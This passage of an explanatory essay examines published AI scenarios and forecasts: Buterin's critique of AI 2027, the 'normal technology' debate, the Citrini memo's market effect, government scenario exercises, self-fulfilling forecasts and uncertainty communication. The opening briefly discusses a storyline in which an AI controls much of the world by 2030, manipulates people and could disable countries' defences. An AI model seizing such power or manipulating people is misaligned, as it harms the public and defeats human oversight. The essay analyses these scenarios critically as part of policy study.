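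He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If everyone has good AI tools for finding software flaws, developers can fix the flaws before release. People can also use their own AI systems to check what a manipulative AI tells them. The defences need not be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack with a good chance of partly failing.

Buterin lists conditions that must hold for his arguments to work, including that the AI can't disable every country's defences at once and doesn't already control the local authorities that run them. These conditions are open to dispute, because the AI in the story controls a great deal by 2030. He also admits that his arguments are speculative, don't cover every weapon in the story, and become more convincing if AI arrives later than 2027. Even so, they expose a real gap in the plot. They also led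 him to a different policy. He reasons that if one dominant AI is itself the danger, racing to build it first makes everyone less safe, while spreading defensive technology widely helps. He still favours slowing down superintelligence, as AI 2027 does.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented a rival view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected large effects on the economy, but over decades, because organisations have to find uses for a new invention, rearrange their work around it and satisfy safety rules. They therefore recommended making society more resilient rather than taking drastic measures against a sudden superintelligence.

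The two works disagree most about whether AI can avoid these delays. In *AI 2027*, the decisive changes happen inside one company, where AI improves AI before most of the economy has adopted it, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ability gained in a laboratory turns into power over the outside world so quickly.

The *AI 2027* team answered with a 2025 post, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In November 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, members of both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of general intelligence, and that such an AI, if it arrived soon, would not be normal. This narrowed the dispute from how to describe AI to whether and when it will reach that threshold.

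Events since then have not shown whether *AI 2027* or Narayanan and Kapoor's account is more accurate. AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, while large effects on employment have yet to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts that combination, but *AI 2027* also describes little disruption to jobs before its final phase.

### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

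On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. People who lose well-paid jobs stop spending and default on their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans. By mid-2028, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen by 38%.

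The report soon had 24.4 million views on the social network X, according to ForkLog. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Accounts differed widely in how confidently they blamed the report. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said a work of fiction may have "partly caused" the dip. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the report the primary reason for the selling, but noted that its authors had said it was not a prediction. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) said outright that the report had caused share prices to tumble.

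On the Friday of that weekend, the Supreme Court ruled against many of President Trump's tariffs, which renewed uncertainty over trade. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* cited this alongside AI as a cause of the fall in stocks. Reports from The Edge Singapore, PBS and the market service Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* show that individual companies also had bad news.

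| Company | Fall on 23 February | Reason given in reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic said its AI could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers |
| KKR (private equity) | 9% | Stakes in software companies, and another firm's limits on withdrawals |
| American Express | 7% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | Over 6.5% | The Citrini scenario |
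| United Airlines | 5% | Snow and high winds |

The strongest evidence that the scenario had some effect is that delivery and payment companies, which feature in its plot, fell several times as far as the market. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, also described the selling as moving from software into finance. But traders had been able to read the piece since Sunday, and the S&P 500 still opened roughly flat that morning and briefly rose.

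Investors were already selling such shares before Citrini published. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported a larger fall of 1.6% on 12 February, ten days earlier, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. An index of software shares had lost more than 30% since October, according to *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (Reuters, 2026). Earlier in February, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer comparing the moment to the weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic had drawn 85 million views (Fortune, 2026).

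Even if the scenario explained the whole 1% fall, investors need not have believed it. If shares would lose 38% in the crisis, raising its probability by just 2.6 percentage points would lower their expected value by about 1%, by a rough calculation that ignores the years in between. A proper test would compare companies featured in the scenario with similar companies that weren't, in the minutes after publication. But Citrini published while the market was closed, so Monday's prices reflected both the scenario and the tariff news, and their effects can't be cleanly separated. The Dow Jones index rose by 0.79% on Tuesday, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Decline on Week Start* (2026).

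Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, reportedly said he would not have released the piece for free had he known it could move the market. This account comes from an aggregator, GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026), so his exact words are uncertain.

#### What Citadel Securities disputed

Citrini's critics had current economic data to draw on, unlike most critics of *AI 2027*. Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg summarises. It reported that advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier and that workers' daily use of AI was stable. Citadel argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then level off, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power. As demand raised the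 price of computing power, some human workers would become cheaper than AI again, and companies would keep them.

Its main objection was that when AI makes goods cheaper to produce, somebody receives the savings as lower prices, profits or taxes, and most of that money returns to the economy. Spending collapses only if workers lose their income and the owners of AI spend and invest almost nothing.

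That is a serious problem for the two-year crash in the story. The job figures are weaker evidence, since advertisements from early 2026 can't refute events set in 2028. Workers could also do badly without a crash. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause" in Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose but wages stagnated. Citrini may therefore have been right to worry about who gains from AI, even if it was wrong about how the harm would come about. Nick Ferres, an investment manager, told Reuters he would take the story seriously but not literally.

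### Scenarios written for officials

Official scenario sets have smaller audiences and a more specific purpose. Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wanted GO-Science's scenarios to become a "shared baseline" for long-term planning across government, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). GO-Science asks departments to consider how they would meet their objectives in each future and what they would need to monitor to see it coming. It also suggests backcasting, in which a team picks a future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed now.

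These are intended uses. The clearest case of actual use is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the five scenarios for its own exercise. This shows that a department used the scenarios, but not that they changed a decision. Even a changed decision would be hard to credit to one source, because officials might also have read *AI 2027*.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on 26 tabletop games about AI-driven economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with former officials, business leaders and others. Each game had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours, so the games took at most about 830 hours of people's time in total, compared with 1.4 million hours spent watching the video about *AI 2027*. Unlike the video's viewers, the players had to respond to a crisis. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining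 or unemployment systems could respond. But because the games began with a crisis, their agreement is better evidence of how unprepared governments are than of how likely the crisis is.

The two kinds of scenario also influence each other. CFG, the Brussels think tank that published five scenarios in July 2025, sought informal feedback from existing projects, including *AI 2027*. A policymaker who has not read that storyline may still encounter some of its ideas in a more sober format.

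New scenario sets keep appearing for other audiences. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, offered business leaders several possible paths. It is too recent for anyone to judge its effect, and view counts will be little help in judging it later. GO-Science could provide better evidence about its own set by publishing a short list of the plans that departments amended after testing them, with the scenario that exposed each problem.

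## How publishing a scenario can change beliefs and outcomes

Reflexivity is the effect of a published forecast or scenario on the events it describes. For example, when a department amends a plan after testing it against a scenario, it slightly changes the future that the scenario describes.

A published scenario can make a future easier to imagine, so that people prepare for something they had not thought of. It can also give others a date to argue from, as *AI 2027* did. Scenario names such as Take-Off and Slow Burn let officials and their critics refer briefly to a long list of assumptions. Some readers also act on what they read, as investors may have done when they sold shares after the Citrini memo.

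Some experimental evidence supports the effect on imagination. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with people who read a story and people who read and discussed one. Participants named possible harms, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. In the control group, three types (worse health, loss of services and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. Only the discussion group named cultural or political harms.

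The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more types of harm. The scores were 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for readers and 3.70 for readers who also discussed the story, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types. Discussion added more than reading did, which is a reason to prefer workshops to reports that officials read alone. But a longer list of harms isn't necessarily more accurate, and the researchers did not test whether people judged the likelihood of each harm any better.

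### Forecasts that stay correct after people respond

People's response to a published forecast can make it wrong when it would have been correct if kept private (a self-defeating forecast), or correct when it would otherwise have been wrong (a self-fulfilling forecast).

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital network next year. If she publishes nothing, the chance is 60%. If she publishes a figure, hospitals strengthen their defences in proportion to it, so that

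true probability = 0.6 − 0.5 × published probability

| Published probability | True probability after hospitals respond |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Her private estimate of 60% is self-defeating, because publishing it lowers the chance to 30%. If she then publishes 30%, hospitals relax and the chance rises to 45%. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to a critic, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani recalled that people once took this apparently endless cycle as a sign that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible.

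*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) proved that a public forecast can be correct even when people respond to it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) writes the relationship as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the outcome and R describes how people's response changes the outcome. A published forecast P* is correct if R(P*) = P*. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded, meaning that the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a probability always does.

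When the forecast is a probability, at least one figure will be correct after it is published. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the true probability can't be lower than her figure, and if she publishes 100%, it can't be higher. Since the true probability never jumps as she raises her figure from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal somewhere along the way. In the hospital example, they are equal when P = 0.6 − 0.5P, so 1.5P = 0.6 and P = 0.4, which makes 40% the only published forecast that is correct.

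A less accurate public forecast can be more useful. If the forecaster published a 60% chance of shutdown for each of a hundred networks like this, about 30 would shut down. She would look badly overconfident, although her warnings would have prevented about 30 other shutdowns. Publishing 40% would make her perfectly calibrated but prevent only about 20. An exaggerated forecast of 100% would prevent 50, at least until hospitals noticed the exaggeration and stopped believing her. Anyone who grades warnings about AI has the same problem. A forecast may fail because people acted on it or because it was a bad forecast, so a forecaster who claims to have prevented something should be able to show who acted and what they did.

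#### Why the correct figure may be out of reach

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct forecast exists under certain conditions, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know R, including how much people will believe her. If hospitals responded only half as strongly, the correct figure would be 48% instead of 40%.

She could try to find it by repeated revision. That works in the first example because each error is half the size of the last. She would publish 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%. But suppose the true probability is 0.9 − 1.5P, with a minimum of zero. The correct figure is now 36%. If she starts at 40%, her revisions swing further and further from it until they alternate between 0% and 90%.

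Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the analysis to an economy with uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

Policy triggers can also break the continuity condition. Suppose a government will ban a risky AI product if the published chance of a disaster reaches 50%, and the actual chance is 10% with the ban and 70% without it. No single published figure can then be right, because any figure below 50% leaves the product legal and is too low, while any figure of 50% or more triggers the ban and is too high.

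The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both conditional probabilities, 70% without a ban and 10% with one. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a different reason. They argue that decision-makers who are given only a 20% chance of an event learn little about how their own choices would change that chance. Conditional forecasts are therefore a good default for any AI outcome that the audience can influence.

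### Moore's law and other forecasts that people help to come true

Whether a forecast tends to defeat or fulfil itself depends on how people respond to one another. In Palacio-Vera's model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like customers who withdraw their savings because they expect a run on the bank.

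When people copy one another, several contradictory forecasts can each be correct if published. Suppose investors fund an AI project mainly when they expect other investors to fund it. If the published chance of success is 20% or less, the project attracts little funding and its true chance is 10%. If the published chance is 80% or more, it attracts plenty and its true chance is 90%. Between 20% and 80%, the true chance rises linearly with the published one. A published forecast of 10%, 50% or 90% would therefore be correct. A forecaster who published 90% for many such projects could be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the technology, because the forecasts would attract the funding that made them correct.

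The best-known industrial example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. Sarma and colleagues describe how it became a shared plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep up with the predicted pace would fall behind its competitors.

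A shared date is useful when many companies depend on one another. A chip maker planning a new factory needs its suppliers to have new machines ready at about the same time, and neither side wants to invest years before the other is ready. But we can't tell from this how much of the progress the forecast caused. Competition would have pushed companies to improve their chips anyway, and even if they had all agreed on a date, they could not have made chips that were physically impossible.

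Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts have similar effects. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They also note that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. These suggestions are reasonable, but they don't measure the effects. An optimistic forecast can also make regulation seem more urgent, which could slow development, so it isn't clear whether forecasting rapid AI progress makes it more or less likely.

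### Whether AI storylines speed up a race

Critics of *AI 2027* fear that the story helps to cause the race it describes. A company whose managers think superintelligence is twenty years away would lose little by pausing for six months. If they think it is two years away and a rival is close behind, they might lose the lead by pausing that long. A story that convinces both companies of the shorter timeline gives each a reason to hurry, even if both would prefer to slow down together.

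*AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. It says that its authors are "emphatically" not doing this and that they hope the events it depicts will not happen. The footnote is good evidence of their intentions, particularly since they later published a plan for delaying superintelligence, but it is not much evidence of how readers respond.

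Vice President JD Vance, the most powerful known reader, told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read the piece. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Critics can point out that he still worried about China after reading a story about losing control of AI, and defenders can answer that he was at least willing to discuss a pause. Neither side can show that the story changed his mind, because American officials had been treating technology as a contest with China for years before it appeared.

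The argument that such stories attract investment has a similar problem with cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the resulting growth made more people worry about its dangers. The timing fits, since the large public warnings of 2023 came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This doesn't rule out that such stories also attracted investment, especially later on.

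There is better evidence that warnings about AI catastrophe have influenced politics. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) call such futures "performative", meaning that describing them has effects in the world. They note that the president of the European Commission repeated one group's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The same group helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it.

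In these examples, warnings prompted proposals to restrain AI companies, which is the opposite of speeding up a race. The examples don't cover the warnings' effect on investors or the companies themselves. They also predate *AI 2027*, so they are evidence about warnings of catastrophe in general, not about that storyline.

### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Another objection is that stories about future AI draw attention away from the harm existing systems do. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They argue that people start by treating superintelligence as possible, end up treating it as given, and then debate how to control it instead of what kinds of AI they want. They also argue that putting probabilities on unprecedented events gives guesses a false precision.

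As evidence, they cite $336 million that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship it supported that placed someone in the office of an American senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about advanced AI have had resources and influence, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms or that the senator would have spent more time on them.

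Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The participants were American, except in the second experiment, which also included Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated several effects of AI.

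The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Results for present harms were mixed.

| Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of present harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
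| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure in the table was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The drop of 0.42 is what the critics would predict, and it nearly reached significance, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. So there is no consistent sign that such headlines make people care less about present harms.

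That is fairly strong evidence against one version of the objection, although reading five headlines is very different from spending an hour with a detailed storyline. It doesn't address the version that Müller and Spielkamp care about most, which concerns institutions. People can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, also concludes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

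### How members of the public respond to scenarios and dates

Few studies have shown the public complete AI scenarios. For its first set of scenarios, GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to run workshops with 32 people in three places. The participants, who varied in background and in their opinions of AI, each attended one workshop in person and another online. They ranked four factors by importance (safety, capability, use and constraints), discussed summaries of the five scenarios, then ranked the factors again.

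Participants agreed that safety mattered most and should never be sacrificed for better capability. They found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. Many saw job losses as inevitable, and they wanted the government to regulate companies and help people to retrain. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, because it avoided the main risks of the others. Some thought avoiding those risks would be worth the money wasted on AI in that scenario.

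GO-Science deliberately left favourable futures and any new British policy out of its scenarios, which makes the results hard to interpret. People who read about a government doing nothing while problems grow will probably conclude that it should do something. The facilitators explained this design to participants, and participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios. The workshops had only 32 participants and no comparison group, so they are a good source of reasons people give for their views, but they can't show how common those views are or whether the scenarios changed them.

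A larger experiment tested whether an earlier date makes people more worried. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job losses. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, but their views on policy were the same.

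UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that when each date was considered separately, only 2060 significantly increased worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. That is possible, but a significant result for 2060 and insignificant ones for 2026 and 2030 don't establish that the dates had different effects. The experiment also took place well before the AI systems of 2026, and a warning of imminent disruption might be more believable now.

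Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that the public responds more to messages about job losses, damaged relationships and mental health problems than to messages about human extinction. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to learn which messages work, but also an interest in finding that the public can be mobilised.

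Given these studies, a date or a few headlines probably won't change public opinion much. But the studies don't rule out a large effect on the few officials, investors and company leaders who can do more about a scenario than most readers can.

### How to publish a range without losing trust

Publishers sometimes worry that readers will trust a forecast less if it comes with a wide range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this for statistics. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average ratings,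 with higher figures meaning more uncertainty or more trust.

| What people read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the uncertainty in the range, but they did not trust the number or its source significantly less. The sentence that mentioned uncertainty without giving a range reduced trust in both, although the effect on trust in the source did not appear in the second experiment. The range also told readers how large the uncertainty was, so the comparison was not only between numbers and words. A follow-up paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that an unquantified statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the information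 more than a range did, and it advises communicators not to replace a known range with a general statement.

Readers don't all respond to ranges in the same way. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

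The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues concern present and past facts, which someone could in principle check. A range for the arrival of human-level AI is a forecast that nobody can confirm by counting, so readers may reasonably trust it less. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite research showing that people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. Their results therefore make ranges look promising for AI forecasts, but don't show that ranges would do as little harm to trust there.

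Forecasters should aim to inform readers as well as keep their trust. If a date for human-level AI is very uncertain, readers should put less weight on it. If they are just as confident in the date after seeing a range, the range may not have informed them.

Using words instead of numbers brings a different problem. Readers differ considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely", according to a large body of research cited by van der Bles and colleagues. When GO-Science writes that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, one reader might take this to mean 60% and another 90%. Numerical ranges leave some room for interpretation too. People's prior beliefs about climate change and gun laws, for example, affected how they read ranges on those subjects. Someone who already expects AI soon may read "2028 to 2040" as "probably 2028".

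Readers may also fail to notice how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure in their second experiment, and this did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. If the same is true of forecasts, many readers will react to "2028 to 2040" much as they would to "2029 to 2031".

It would therefore help to explain what a range means for the outcomes that matter. The ministry's second adviser could write, "My median is 2030. There is an 80% chance that the systems arrive between 2028 and 2040, and a 10% chance that they arrive later or never." Before publication, she could show this version to some readers and only the range to others, then ask both groups how surprised they would be if the systems had not arrived by 2035.
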